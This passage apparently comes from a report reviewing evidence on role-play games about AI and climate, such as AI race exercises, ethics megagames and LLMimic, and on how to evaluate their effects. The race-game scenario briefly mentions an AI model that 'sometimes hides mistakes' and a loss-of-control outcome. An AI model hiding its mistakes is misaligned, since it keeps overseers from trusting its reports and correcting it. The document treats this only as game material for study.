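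The advantage may also be specific to conflicts. In *Wisdom of group forecasts*, Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence (2012) had 39 business students forecast sales of 20 products in groups of three. In seven groups, the students played a forecasting executive, a marketing director and a production director, while the other six groups had no roles. The role-players' average error was 10.4%, against 11.7% for the others, but with so few groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

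For an awareness exercise, the most important limitation of Green's studies is that they use the group's decision as the forecast. Nobody asked the players whether they understood the conflict better. Two students could start a war in the game because each gets angry, and so predict a real war, without either being able to explain it. Wright asked whether people who had played part of a conflict could then predict how the real one would end, which is much closer to what an organiser needs to know about the official.

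Talking with others does help people forecast in other settings. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review from an American foreign policy think tank, finds that groups generally forecast better than individuals, especially when everyone takes part on equal terms. The benefit disappears when someone at the top makes the decisions, and overconfident members can also remove it. An AI race game often has a president in charge and a confident player who knows more about AI than everyone else. The debrief may be the first time the quieter players can question either of them.

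### What research on debriefs has measured

There is strong evidence that debriefs improve performance. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with a control group. The effect was 0.67 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who had a debrief ahead of about three quarters of those who had not. A larger meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

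These studies of debriefs mostly concern tasks that people can do well or badly, such as handling a simulated medical emergency. After a team discusses what went wrong and tries again, an observer can see whether it has improved. But an official who plays a game about an AI race will probably never run an AI company, and no observer knows the right way to handle the race. The research makes it plausible that a debrief will help players learn a lesson, but it gives no reason to think the lesson will be true.

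Avin and colleagues want their debrief to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, and to help players internalise what they have learned. These aims can conflict. If the facilitator is wrong about how an AI race would unfold, a debrief that only helps players internalise the lesson will entrench the mistake. It makes sense to check the lesson before reinforcing it.

### Three mistakes that a debrief can correct

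Roles can bias how people read the same facts. In a 1961 experiment that Önkal and colleagues describe, people produced different forecasts from the same numbers depending on whether they played a cost analyst or a sales analyst. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995), pairs of people read the same file on a motorcycle accident, with one person representing the injured rider and the other the driver. Each side's prediction of what a judge would award leaned towards its own interest. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who read the file first.

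In the race scenario, the chief executive may read the report that the model "sometimes hides mistakes" as describing an ordinary fault, while the head of safety may read it as a warning. An organiser can reduce this problem by handing out the scenario before the roles. In the debrief, the facilitator can return to that sentence and ask each player to name the weakest point in their own role's case. Babcock and two of the same colleagues later tried a similar exercise before bargaining began, and failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The exercise may work less well after players have spent hours defending a position. Önkal and colleagues found that role-players stayed strongly committed to their parts and agreed less with their own group's forecasts than people without roles did.

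Players can also mistake enjoyment for learning. In King and Janis's experiment on the draft, people who read the message aloud were much more satisfied with their performance than those who improvised, yet only the improvisers changed their opinions. The business students in the sales experiment said how much they had enjoyed it, but those who role-played were not reliably more accurate. An official's praise for the AI race game therefore doesn't show how much the official learned.

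A facilitator can find out more by asking the official to explain, without using the word "greed", why the company refused to wait. The facilitator can then change the scenario so that inspectors could verify that the Chinese company had also paused. An official who has understood the race should see that this weakens the main reason for refusing, and should be able to say what the inspectors would need to examine. Someone who remembers only the shouting and the deadline will struggle to answer.

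The hardest mistake to correct is believing that an outcome is likely because it is vivid. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory, though neither group had learned anything new about the campaign. The effect may be even stronger for an official who has role-played a catastrophe, which involves much more than imagining one for a minute.

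The facilitator can begin by rolling the die ten more times. On average, the model will be safe in six or seven of those rolls, so everyone can see that the same decisions often lead to a different ending. The facilitator should add that whoever wrote the rules guessed the one in three chance of disaster.

Players can then divide their estimate into parts. Suppose that before the game the official saw a 50% chance that a real company would refuse the delay, and a 10% chance that refusing would lead to a loss of control, which together give a risk of 5%. After the game, the official puts the risk at 20%. The arguments about the Chinese company may be a good reason to raise the first figure to 70%, but the die roll is no reason to change the second, so the new estimate should be 7%. If the official still puts the risk at 20%, the facilitator can ask what evidence from outside the game supports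 it.

Telling players that the ending was partly luck may not stop it from influencing their beliefs. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false scores on a test of whether they could tell real suicide notes from invented ones. Even after learning that the scores were random, people who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than those who had received low ones. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how first impressions survive after the evidence for them is discredited. A facilitator could likewise warn players that the catastrophe will probably keep feeling likely for some time because they lived through it in the game.

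## Games for students and the public, and the measured effects of AI games

Psychologists have tested separate parts of role-play since the 1950s, but an organiser needs to know how a whole game about AI affects its players. A few teams have studied this, mostly with students and volunteers and mostly through short questionnaires, which can mislead in several ways.

### How to read an evaluation

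Suppose a city council runs a game about AI, and afterwards 60% of the players say regulating AI is urgent. The council can't tell whether the game changed their views unless it also asked them beforehand. A before-and-after survey works best when each player's two forms carry the same code number, so the evaluator can see who changed their answers. Otherwise the average can rise because bored players left before the second questionnaire.

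Even a matched survey can't show that the game caused the change. Players may have learned more from the introductory talk, or the first questionnaire may have set them thinking. A control group helps with both problems. Suppose 40% of the players and 40% of a similar group think regulation is urgent at the start, and the second group then hears a lecture as long as the game. If the figure rises to 60% among the players and 55% among those who heard the lecture, the game moved people only five percentage points further than the lecture did. The evaluator should assign people at random, because those who would choose role-play over a lecture probably differ in other ways too.

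Most AI games attract volunteers who already care about AI. These players may have little room to become more concerned, which would make an effective game look useless, or they may be unusually open to its message, which would make it look more effective than it is. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how a game would affect policymakers who attend reluctantly.

Players can also often guess which answer the organiser wants. If an unregulated AI has just destroyed the world in the game, they can easily tell which answer to a question about regulation is expected, especially when the game's designer collects the forms. It is harder for players to simply give the expected answer when the evaluator asks for an explanation or sets a task. Asking again a month or two later shows whether any effect outlasted the excitement of the game.

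Counting players can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. If the council holds ten sessions of 12 players, it will collect 120 surveys, but answers from the same session will be similar because those players had the same facilitator, listened to the same confident player and saw the same ending. If answers within a session correlate at 0.1, the "design effect", the factor by which this similarity reduces the effective sample size, is 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1. The 120 surveys then provide about as much information as 120 / 2.1 ≈ 57 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 60% figure is about 13 percentage points either way instead of 9.

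The same 120 players are worth more in many small sessions than in a few large ones.

| Sessions | Players in each | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 6 | 1.5 | 80 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.1 | 57 |
| 4 | 30 | 3.9 | 31 |
| 2 | 60 | 6.9 | 17 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a single session provides no more statistical information than ten independent people would, however many people play. The 0.1 is an assumption, and the real figure could easily be higher in a game with one dramatic ending. The limit is a problem for measuring the effects of megagames, whose main appeal is that dozens of people play at once.

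### Two megagames about AI ethics

The Amsterdam megagame on AI and ethics began with a 50-minute trial at a festival on 10 October 2024. Bouwer's *Piloting the Megagame at Society 5.0 Festival* describes four teams. Two ran companies developing AI applications, and two ran nations with problems that AI might ease, such as an ageing population that makes medical care expensive. The applications need data and energy, so a nation that wants cheaper care has to decide how much of its citizens' privacy to risk. Companies can bargain with the data they own. Each team also has a trust level, which affects its negotiations with the others.

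Teams argue for their plans before a game controller, who uses dice to help decide what happens. Each player also has a character whose goals may conflict with the team's or society's. Hats and costumes help players get into their roles.

Seven players and three observers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Eight of the ten were satisfied, and seven agreed that they could give at least two examples of AI helping to solve a social problem, though some said they had known this already. Only about half agreed with the statements about environmental risks, other people's perspectives and the complexity of the ethical issues, and most of the rest were neutral. Bouwer concludes that the demonstration was too short to meet all its learning objectives. There was time for only two rounds, and several players were unsure what they were trying to achieve.

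One player enjoyed playing "the bad guy" because it showed how easy it is to invoke innovation without thinking about the downsides. This player seems to have become more suspicious of the argument, whereas Greenwald's students considered a position more fairly when they expected to defend it. Both reactions could count as learning, but asking players whether they "understand other perspectives" would not distinguish them.

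Another participant wanted an activist or watchdog role to represent the public, and the full game that December included an activist and a journalist. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* describes nine rounds in which teams started with unequal resources, as real countries do. In one round, a cyberattack grounded all air traffic, so teams could no longer send anyone across the room to negotiate. Nations had to decide whether to share advanced safety methods with competitors to prevent a possible catastrophe, and companies had to choose between profit and privacy when developing new tools.

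In an interview, one person said it is easy to let morals slide when there are material goals to pursue. This may well be true of AI companies, but players would probably feel the same in any game that gives them material goals. The university promised to report later on how players' understanding of AI ethics had changed, but its description of the day contains no figures. Even with figures, thirty players in one room would provide only about as much information as eight independent people if the correlation between their responses were 0.1.

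The Responsible AI UK programme has tried to use a megagame as a research tool. Its *Gaming Ethics Across Borders* describes a project that Loughborough University led between January and March 2026, with partners including the University of Tasmania. The researchers ran linked workshops in Britain and Australia with the same rules and scenarios. Players had to deal with misinformation, make trade-offs about fairness, and decide how far to trust an AI system's recommendations. The last decision also involves accountability, because someone has to answer for following bad advice.

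Comparing British and Australian players can show whether they reason differently, but it does not replace a control group, because everybody played. Unless there were many workshops, a difference between the countries could also come from the facilitators or from who signed up. The participants were students, researchers and practitioners already interested in AI, digital technology or behavioural science.

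RAi UK reports that participants "consistently" said the game helped them think more critically about trust, fairness, accountability and human oversight. It gives no numbers, although the project collected qualitative and quantitative data in each country. People are also poor judges of how critically they think. A more convincing test would give a flawed AI recommendation to players and to people who have not played, and compare how many in each group notice the flaw.

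### A citizens' council that records opinions

The EU's TechEthos project designed a game to capture the public's attitudes, values and concerns rather than change them. Players form a citizens' council and discuss which new technologies belong in their ideal world.

*Citizen awareness and attitudes towards emerging technologies* (Sahota, 2023) reports on 20 workshops in Austria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Serbia, Spain and Sweden. The workshops lasted four hours and had an average of 16 participants. Their subjects included climate engineering, brain technologies, virtual reality and natural language processing, the field of AI that produces chatbots. The project had already held 90-minute "science cafés" in the same countries, at which speakers introduced the technologies and answered questions.

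Participants were excited about chatbots and text analysis, which they expected to make work easier. They worried about affective computing, meaning software that detects or responds to people's emotions, because of possible misuse and the loss of privacy. Nearly half were not really aware that it existed. Participants often accepted a technology on condition that someone prevented a particular harm or took responsibility for it. An ordinary opinion poll might record this as a yes, but council members in the game have to state their conditions, which brings fairness and accountability into the discussion.

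After play, more than 70% of participants were excited about how the technologies might develop and about 50% were concerned, so many must have been both. These figures come from a survey taken only after play, so they can't show whether the game made participants more excited. Nearly half had come out of curiosity about technology, and another 12.5% because they were passionate about it. That 12.5% was 40 people, which implies about 320 respondents. Even if answers within groups had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would be equivalent to about 128 independent people, far more than in any other group game described here with published results, but it still would not represent Europeans who are uninterested in technology.

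Teaching the players also makes the game a worse record of public opinion, because the more they learn in four hours, the less they resemble the public whose views the organisers wanted.

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, also used a game to study its players. They designed sessions of about an hour on digital privacy, in which each player created a character and a researcher led the story. A language model then used the players' notes and the researchers' observations to try to predict what each person would decide in new situations, and its predictions were better when these records were richer.

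The method could help software designers find out what users care about, but De Ninno and colleagues did not set out to measure whether players left with a better understanding of privacy. They discuss ways of making players feel responsible for a moral choice, such as time limits, attachment to characters and irreversible consequences. An organiser could use these to make a decision about someone's medical records feel more like a real choice.

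### Bribing Congress in a machine learning class

In *Educating a Responsible AI Workforce*, Weichert and Eldardiry (2025) evaluated Congress vs. Evil Inc., a game used in two lectures on AI ethics and policy. The lectures came at the end of a graduate machine learning course at a large American university in autumn 2024. The game borrows from the party game Mafia, in which players with secret information work against the rest.

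Some students lead Evil Inc., a technology company. Others are members of Congress, and the rest are voters. At the start, only the company's leaders learn what it has to hide. In one scenario, its language model succeeds only because the design is secret, so the company wants to stop a law that would require disclosure. A round then works as follows:

1. The company hands out a limited number of bribe cards to members of Congress. If a bribe exceeds a member's threshold, that member has to vote against the law.
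2. At a public hearing, each member makes a statement or questions the company's chief executive, played by the instructor.
3. Congress votes.
4. The voters, who have seen the speeches and votes but not the bribes, can remove one member.

The company wins if the key regulation fails, and the voters win if it passes. Members of Congress win if they keep their seats, whether or not the regulation passes.

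These rules give voters a real decision about accountability, since they have to work out whether a member who opposed a law had taken a bribe. Members have less to decide, because a large enough bribe determines their vote and they can choose only how to explain it. A member who took no money could still oppose a badly written law on its merits, but naming the company Evil Inc. does little to encourage players to look for honest objections. Weichert and Eldardiry exaggerated on purpose to make the game quick to learn, and used the debrief to draw attention to the conflict of interests behind the joke.

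Students took one anonymous survey before the first lecture and another after the second. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Students who agreed | Before (17 surveys) | After (13 surveys) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "I can discuss AI regulation with friends or peers" | 41% (7) | 62% (8) |
| "I can implement AI policies in my work" | 59% (10) | 69% (9) |
| "I am interested in AI policy as a career" | 18% (3) | 38% (5) |

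The share of students interested in a policy career more than doubled, but the number rose only from three to five. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in five. The forms had no codes to match each student's responses, so nobody can tell whether two students became interested or two who were already interested came only to the second lecture. Attendance was optional and the final exam was over, so only 20 to 30 of the 40 enrolled students came to each lecture.

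Students' attitudes to AI ethics hardly changed. Weichert and Eldardiry think this is because computer science students form their attitudes mainly by using AI themselves, and they do not see it as a fault in the module. The survey can't show whether they are right or whether two lectures and a game were just not very persuasive. The lack of change does suggest that students were not simply giving the answers their instructor wanted, since their attitudes should then have changed too.

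The surveys also can't isolate the game's effect, because students answered before one lecture and after both. Twelve of the 13 found the lectures interesting. Only two named a favourite part, and both chose the game. Some wanted better incentives, because voters had no particular reason to care about any law and so removed few members. Weichert and Eldardiry suggest giving each voter a card with a view on regulation, in proportions taken from real opinion polls. The cards would make the elections more realistic but give voters less freedom to judge.

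### Making fairness something players do

Microsoft's Judgment Call is an older game that makes ethics concrete by having players review an imagined product as people it affects, with a principle such as fairness or privacy in mind. For example, a developer writing a one-star review as a rejected job applicant must say what the system did to that person. Stephanie Ballard, Karen Chappell and Kristen Kennedy presented the game at a design conference in 2019, and *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which is about teaching ethics to groups through role-play and discussion, still cites their paper. Because Judgment Call is as much a design tool as a lesson, the natural test is whether teams find problems they would have missed and then fix them.

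More recent games let players produce the unfairness themselves. In *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI*, Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues (2026) tested two of them with 16 girls aged 13 to 18 during a five-day summer workshop. In Diversity Duel, two pairs compete to make an image generator produce the more diverse picture of a group such as construction workers. They have 45 seconds and six words in the first round, then five words and four words in later rounds. The generator tends to fill any gap with a stereotype, so players have to decide which people to name and which to leave to the generator. All four players then vote on the pictures.

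Secret Agent adds a hidden role. Four players take turns adding two words to a shared prompt, and one of them secretly tries to make the resulting picture less diverse. The agent needs words that sound innocent but introduce a stereotype. The others must explain why a word looks suspicious before they vote on who the agent is, while a separate group judges the picture.

Before Diversity Duel, ten girls thought a set of AI-generated pictures was good and one did not. Afterwards, five thought so and seven did not. The earlier pictures showed doctors and nurses, and the later ones showed executives and their assistants, so the difference could partly come from the pictures. Before Secret Agent, seven girls disagreed with the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful", and afterwards 13 did. The girls had a lesson on stereotypes and biased algorithms that day before they played, and there was no control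 group.

The written answers are better evidence than the totals. Before the game, one girl approved of the generated doctors and nurses because they looked real. Afterward, she said the quality was good but noticed that the generator had used only one gender for each job.

Solyst and colleagues also wanted to teach a harder lesson, that an AI system needs some bias to work and that not all bias is harmful. For example, a picture of construction workers has to follow some expectations for people to recognise them. Disagreeing with the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful" doesn't show that a player has understood this lesson. In the discussion after Secret Agent, one girl still called bias harmful "in any way".

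Evaluators can test understanding more directly by grading explanations. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) studied 30 people who played an hour-long online party game in groups of three. It scored their understanding of generative AI before and after the game as accurate, unclear or flawed. This method identifies players who replaced one mistake with another and those whose understanding got worse. The game involves little role-play, but the same scoring would suit a game about an AI race.

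*AI Odyssey* (Ding and Holland, 2025), a family board game, shows how far feelings and knowledge can diverge. Players take the role of developers at a company called RoboCool, though they spend most of their time exploring rooms, collecting data and training a model. Event cards present ethical problems, such as a hiring system that favours one group of people, and a player removes the problem by playing the right action card. Fairness problems therefore have a ready-made solution, whereas in Diversity Duel the players had to argue about what a fair picture would look like.

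Nine people from three families took a ten-question test before and after playing, and their average score rose by about 0.2 points. On the ethics question, all four people who had been right beforehand got it wrong afterwards, while two others went from wrong to right, which looks more like guessing than learning. One 13-year-old girl became much more confident about learning AI, the largest such gain among the children, but her test score fell by a point. A sample of nine people recruited through friends and relatives can't show whether the game works, but these results do show why evaluators shouldn't accept confidence as a substitute for knowledge.

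### A randomised trial in which people play the machine

The strongest controlled evidence comes from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduced LLMimic, an online tutorial in which a person plays a language model during its training. The player first predicts the next piece of a text, then learns to answer questions by imitating examples, and finally chooses between acceptable answers according to a score that represents human preferences. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the measure of error that real training is meant to reduce.

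Fan and colleagues recruited 313 American adults through a website for paid research and analyzed data from 274, after excluding those who failed attention checks or exceeded interaction limits. They randomly assigned participants to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to Save the Children, give money for no stated cause, or choose a particular hotel. Because people played alone, the study avoided the problem of similar answers within a session.

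The players rated their own knowledge of AI at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video, a moderate difference of a little under 0.6 standard deviations. The players' odds of giving in to the chatbots were also 42% lower, so if the chatbots persuaded half of the video group, they would persuade about 37% of the players. This result was only just statistically significant, and the data are also compatible with an effect close to zero.

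Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, from 5.13 to 4.70, among people who played LLMimic. It also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, which watched a video, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Without the control group, the decline among players would have been attributed to the game. Fan and colleagues suggest that both groups became less trusting because both had heard about AI's limitations.

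The trial's great strength is that it measured people's behavior as well as their self-reports. It is less clear that the role-play caused the difference. LLMimic contained examples of manipulation and had players choose persuasive messages, while the control group watched a history of AI. People who only read the same examples might have resisted the chatbots equally well. Testing this would require another group that received all of LLMimic's content without the role-play.

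Greater resistance also does not necessarily mean better judgement. The chatbots persuaded fewer players in all three situations, including the appeal for Save the Children. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave the charity an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54 in the video group, and gave the chatbot with no cause $43.18, compared with $60.82. Fan and colleagues see this as a sign that players told the two requests apart. The pattern is encouraging, but the averages leave out everyone who refused, and the people who paid may differ between the two groups.

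All participants faced the chatbot right after the tutorial, so the trial doesn't show whether the effect lasts until someone encounters a real fraudster. It also provides little evidence about games in which people negotiate as presidents or company heads, because LLMimic has no other players and no politics. There seem to be no published randomised trials of AI games of that kind.

### What the organisers of policy exercises have measured

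Intelligence Rising's organisers have collected the most promising data. According to CSER, they survey players before and after the game, observe them during it and ask facilitators for their assessments. CSER said academic publications based on this work would follow "shortly". In June 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, reported that it had not yet formally published what it had learned from evaluations going back to 2019. It was preparing a paper on how well the game communicates catastrophic risks and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the facilitators' review of 43 games in February 2025, they still described the evaluations of participants as forthcoming.

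The review has been published, but the evaluation apparently has not. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as missing forms or a small organisation with too much to do, and the delay does not mean that the results were bad. But an organiser who wants to cite Intelligence Rising as proof that role-play changes minds has no published figures to support the claim.

The charity probably has enough players for a useful first answer. It estimates that about 152 people played in 19 recorded games between November 2022 and the spring of 2024, at eight per game. If answers from players in the same game had a correlation of 0.1, the 152 players would provide about as much information as 89 independent people. If all of them had completed matched surveys, there would be roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small average change of 0.3 standard deviations. Some of the answers may come from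 officials, because the charity lists government AI policy and foresight teams among its main groups of clients. The surveys would still need a control group to show that the game had caused any change.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players now arrive knowing more about AI risk than early players did, which moves the discussion on to the harder problems of coordination. An evaluation that compared early players' answers before the game with later players' answers after it would count what people had learned from the news as an effect of the game. Any gain in awareness may also be harder to detect now because so many players are already aware.

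The AI Futures Project writes in *About Us* that many participants have found its exercise helpful, but it does not say how many or what the exercise helped them do.

A version for animal welfare campaigners shows how such a game can affect people who are not AI specialists. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour session in Warsaw in September 2025, where 19 leaders of the animal movement played governments, AI companies, farming businesses, campaigners and others. In the game, war fears and food shortages repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside. One participant said the game had made them sad. Another saw that familiar campaign tactics had no time to work, and concluded that the time left to influence the future for animals was running out fast.

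This is a change of mind about strategy, which is more than most evaluations have found. But Sentient Futures published selected and partly paraphrased comments, and did not report how many players agreed. The organisers also chose the participants for their influence on the movement, wrote the scenario and set its pace. Tactics that need years to work will always fail in a game that lasts four rounds. Sentient Futures warns that the game is not a prediction, but the participant who decided that time was short seems to have treated it partly as one.

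RAND's account of the Robot Insurgency lists what players asked for, but it describes no before-and-after survey and doesn't show whether anyone left with a different view of AI. A player who asked for a back channel to China may have wanted one before the game.

No one appears to have published measurements of whether an AI exercise changed what officials know or believe, whether any change lasted, or whether a briefing of the same length would have worked as well. The same is true for members of the public who play games about losing control of AI, since the games with published results deal with ethics, policy and how AI works. RAND could fill part of this gap more easily than anyone else. Its crises are already scripted, so it could randomly assign some groups to read and discuss the scenario without playing it.

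## What trials of role-play on other subjects found

Until someone tests AI games on officials, the nearest evidence comes from role-play on other subjects. Climate change is a good guide because, like the danger from AI, its danger is distant, uncertain and politically contested, and no single government or company can remove it alone. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, give two reasons for simulating climate change that also apply to AI. The climate responds to greenhouse gases after long delays, so people who wait to learn from experience will learn too late, and nobody can run a controlled experiment on the whole planet.

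People have also had decades to form opinions about climate change. Opinions about AI are newer and may be easier to change, which could make them either more or less accurate.

### A climate summit in an afternoon

In World Climate, players form six delegations to a UN conference: the United States, the European Union, China, India, the other developed countries and the other developing ones. The facilitator, playing a senior UN official, asks them to keep warming well below 2°C. Each delegation decides when its emissions will peak, how fast they will then fall, what to do about forests, and how much money to give to or seek from a UN climate fund. After the delegations bargain and give speeches, the facilitator enters their pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that runs on a laptop in about a second.

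In the designers' experience, the first pledges always fall short, often leaving the world about 3.3°C warmer by 2100. Players are surprised that carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising even after emissions in their plan peak and decline. The facilitator explains this by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub, with emissions as the tap and forests and oceans as the drain. The tap runs about twice as fast as the drain, so the water keeps rising if players turn the tap down only a little. The delegations then negotiate again.

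Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players at 39 sessions in eight countries. The 2,042 participants ranged in age from 11 to over 75, and sessions lasted one and a half to three hours. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowing that people cause climate change | 74 | 85 | 0.27 |
| Knowing its effects | 89 | 92 | 0.35 |
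| Understanding how carbon dioxide builds up | 33 | 50 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 74 | 79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 61 | 65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 81 | 85 | 0.28 |

These gains are modest. A change of 0.35 standard deviations means that the typical player scored higher after the game than about 64% of players had before it. The bathtub lesson is the most impressive result because it corrects a mistake that even highly educated people make, though half the players still made it immediately after the game.

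The study had no control group, and only 42% of participants returned a usable pair of surveys. Members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions. But 44% of participants had to play as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate, and they gained about as much as the volunteers. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to reach officials who would not sign up for a game about AI.

Players who started with the least concern seemed to gain the most. Among the third who felt the least urgency, the average score rose from 59 to 69, a large effect of 0.86 standard deviations, while the top third barely changed. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that the game works well on people who begin with little interest. Some of this gain would probably have appeared without any game, because a group chosen for its low scores always includes people who misread a question or answered in a bad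 mood, and whose second answers move back towards the average. Scores fell slightly, from 97 to 95, among the third who began with the strongest intention to act, which is consistent with this explanation.

The political result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on selecting low scorers. Before playing, 65% of American players who opposed regulating free markets knew that people cause climate change, compared with 86% of those who favoured regulation. Afterwards the figures were 82% and 91%, which narrowed the gap from 21 points to 9. A similar narrowing would be a good result for an AI exercise in a divided legislature.

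Rooney-Varga and colleagues also found that players whose sense of urgency or hope rose tended to report a bigger rise in their intention to act, while gains in knowledge had no significant link to it. They take this as evidence against the idea that people fail to act only because they lack information. The finding is a correlation between answers on the same forms, so it can't show that the feelings came first. If the same pattern holds for AI, a game could make people want to act without teaching them which action would help.

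The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI is that World Climate relies on C-ROADS, a model that reproduces climate records back to 1850 and lets players change assumptions they doubt and see the result. Players surprised by an outcome in World Climate therefore learn something about the real atmosphere, whereas players surprised by a safety roll in Intelligence Rising learn what rules its designers chose. Some of the learning may also come from using the model, without any role-play. Landmann (2024) compared people who used En-ROADS, a related simulator, online with a control group, and found that using it changed their beliefs about the effect of measures such as carbon pricing.

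Even in climate games, accurate physics doesn't settle the political questions. *Exploring the Potential of Digital Games for Climate Education* (Czauderna, 2026) reviewed ten digital games, including one in which the player runs a global planning commission after a worldwide socialist revolution. Czauderna argues that such games contain assumptions about which climate action is desirable as well as a model of the climate.

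### A board game and four towns

Keep Cool's incentives are closer to those of Intelligence Rising. Players represent groups of countries that want to grow rich, and everyone loses if the planet gets too hot. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Polluters learn more* describes a study in which Jasper Meya and Klaus Eisenack (2018) surveyed more than 200 Germans aged 13 to 16 before and after they played the game, and recorded what each player did in it.

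Afterwards, players felt more personal responsibility for the climate, trusted politics more to deal with it and were more optimistic about international cooperation. Those who had cooperated least became more optimistic about cooperation than the others, but less confident in politics. Someone who breaks a treaty in a game about AI might also leave more optimistic about cooperation. But Eisenack helped to design Keep Cool, and the study had no control group.

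Danya Rumore, Todd Schenk and Lawrence Susskind (2016) reported on role-plays for people who would have to carry out a policy. In four coastal New England towns, more than 500 residents and local officials negotiated over how a town should prepare for flooding and other effects of climate change. The organisers based each exercise on climate projections for that town. Participants tended to leave more concerned about local risks and more confident that their town could address them.

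A town suits this kind of exercise unusually well because the person who plays the public works director may meet the real one the next week, and the council has the power to raise a road. National officials who play a race between superpowers have far less control over what happens next. A city's decision about whether to buy an AI system to screen benefit claims would therefore suit these exercises better than a summit on superintelligence. As with World Climate, though, there was no comparison group for the townspeople, and residents who give up an evening to discuss flooding are probably not typical.

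### What random assignment shows

Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues (2026), in *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions*, ran a controlled trial of a compulsory three-hour workshop at ten French universities. Because every student had to take part, they varied the timing of the survey. Students in 82 randomly chosen groups filled it in just before the workshop and served as the control, while those in the other 85 groups filled it in just after.

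The workshop doesn't assign roles, so it only resembles the exercises in this field. After an introductory lesson, students spend eight rounds choosing ways to cut emissions between now and 2050. In some rounds they choose individually, using their own carbon footprint, and in others they decide together as a government would. A simulator shows the effect of their choices after every round.

Among the 1,845 students, support for three unpopular policies was about seven percentage points higher after the workshop. The policies were a tax that would double the price of beef, a ban on flights to places within six hours by train or bus, and a meat-free university canteen. Support for the beef tax was 34% before the workshop. The overall effect was 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for most attempts to change climate opinions with information or appeals to social norms.

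The students did not become more generous. Offered a chance to give part of a possible €100 lottery prize to a climate charity, those surveyed before the workshop pledged an average of €32. Those surveyed afterwards pledged €2.55 less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students' stated support for a beef tax may partly reflect what they thought the organisers wanted to hear, since they had just spent three hours on carbon footprints and agreeing to the tax on a form cost them nothing.

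Six weeks later, the effect on support for the beef tax appeared to be about 20 points, three times as large as on the day of the workshop. An effect that large is hard to believe. Only 330 students answered the second survey, and they were more left-wing, flew less and ate less red meat than the rest. Every student had also taken the workshop by then, so there was no control group. Bradley and colleagues reasonably call the result suggestive.

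An organiser of AI games could copy the design at almost no cost, but would need about 1,600 people, half of them surveyed before play, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 40% to 47%. If they played in sessions of 12 and answers within a session correlated at 0.1, the number would rise to about 3,300 people in some 270 sessions. By comparison, Intelligence Rising's designers reviewed 43 games. RAND, with its hundreds of sessions, may be the only organiser large enough to detect an effect of this size.

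A much darker game had no such effect. In *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, Muradova and Beauvais (2025) describe an online story they wrote, in which the player makes choices while living through floods, fires, drought, erosion and food shortages about a century from now. They randomly assigned 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States to play either this story or a fantasy adventure about a hero on an imaginary island. Participants played alone, and the climate game lasted under 20 minutes.

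Players of the climate game felt more empathy than the fantasy players, by 1.06 standard deviations in Britain and 0.72 in the United States, and they were also sadder and more helpless. But the game had no significant overall effect in either country on their beliefs about climate change, which policies they supported or whether they would sign a petition. There was some evidence that it made them keener to talk about climate change.

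Every path through the story ended badly. Muradova and Beauvais suspect that hopelessness put people off acting, though they did not test this directly. The French students saw their choices reduce emissions, and the rise in their support came mostly with a stronger belief that the policies would work. The two trials differ in too many ways to prove that the ending explains the results. Still, a game that relies on catastrophe may make players feel the danger intensely without moving them to act, unless it also lets them find something that works.

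Assigning roles doesn't guarantee an effect. In a study by Koller and Pahl (2025), 191 Austrian secondary school students played policymakers who had to promote green jobs. They met fictional characters, argued over proposals and voted in three rounds. According to EARA, a European association for research on adolescence, their willingness to join in activism, their faith in collective action and their beliefs about climate change did not change significantly. Students who enjoyed the discussions were more likely to affirm afterwards that climate change is real, but they also tended to be more committed at the start.

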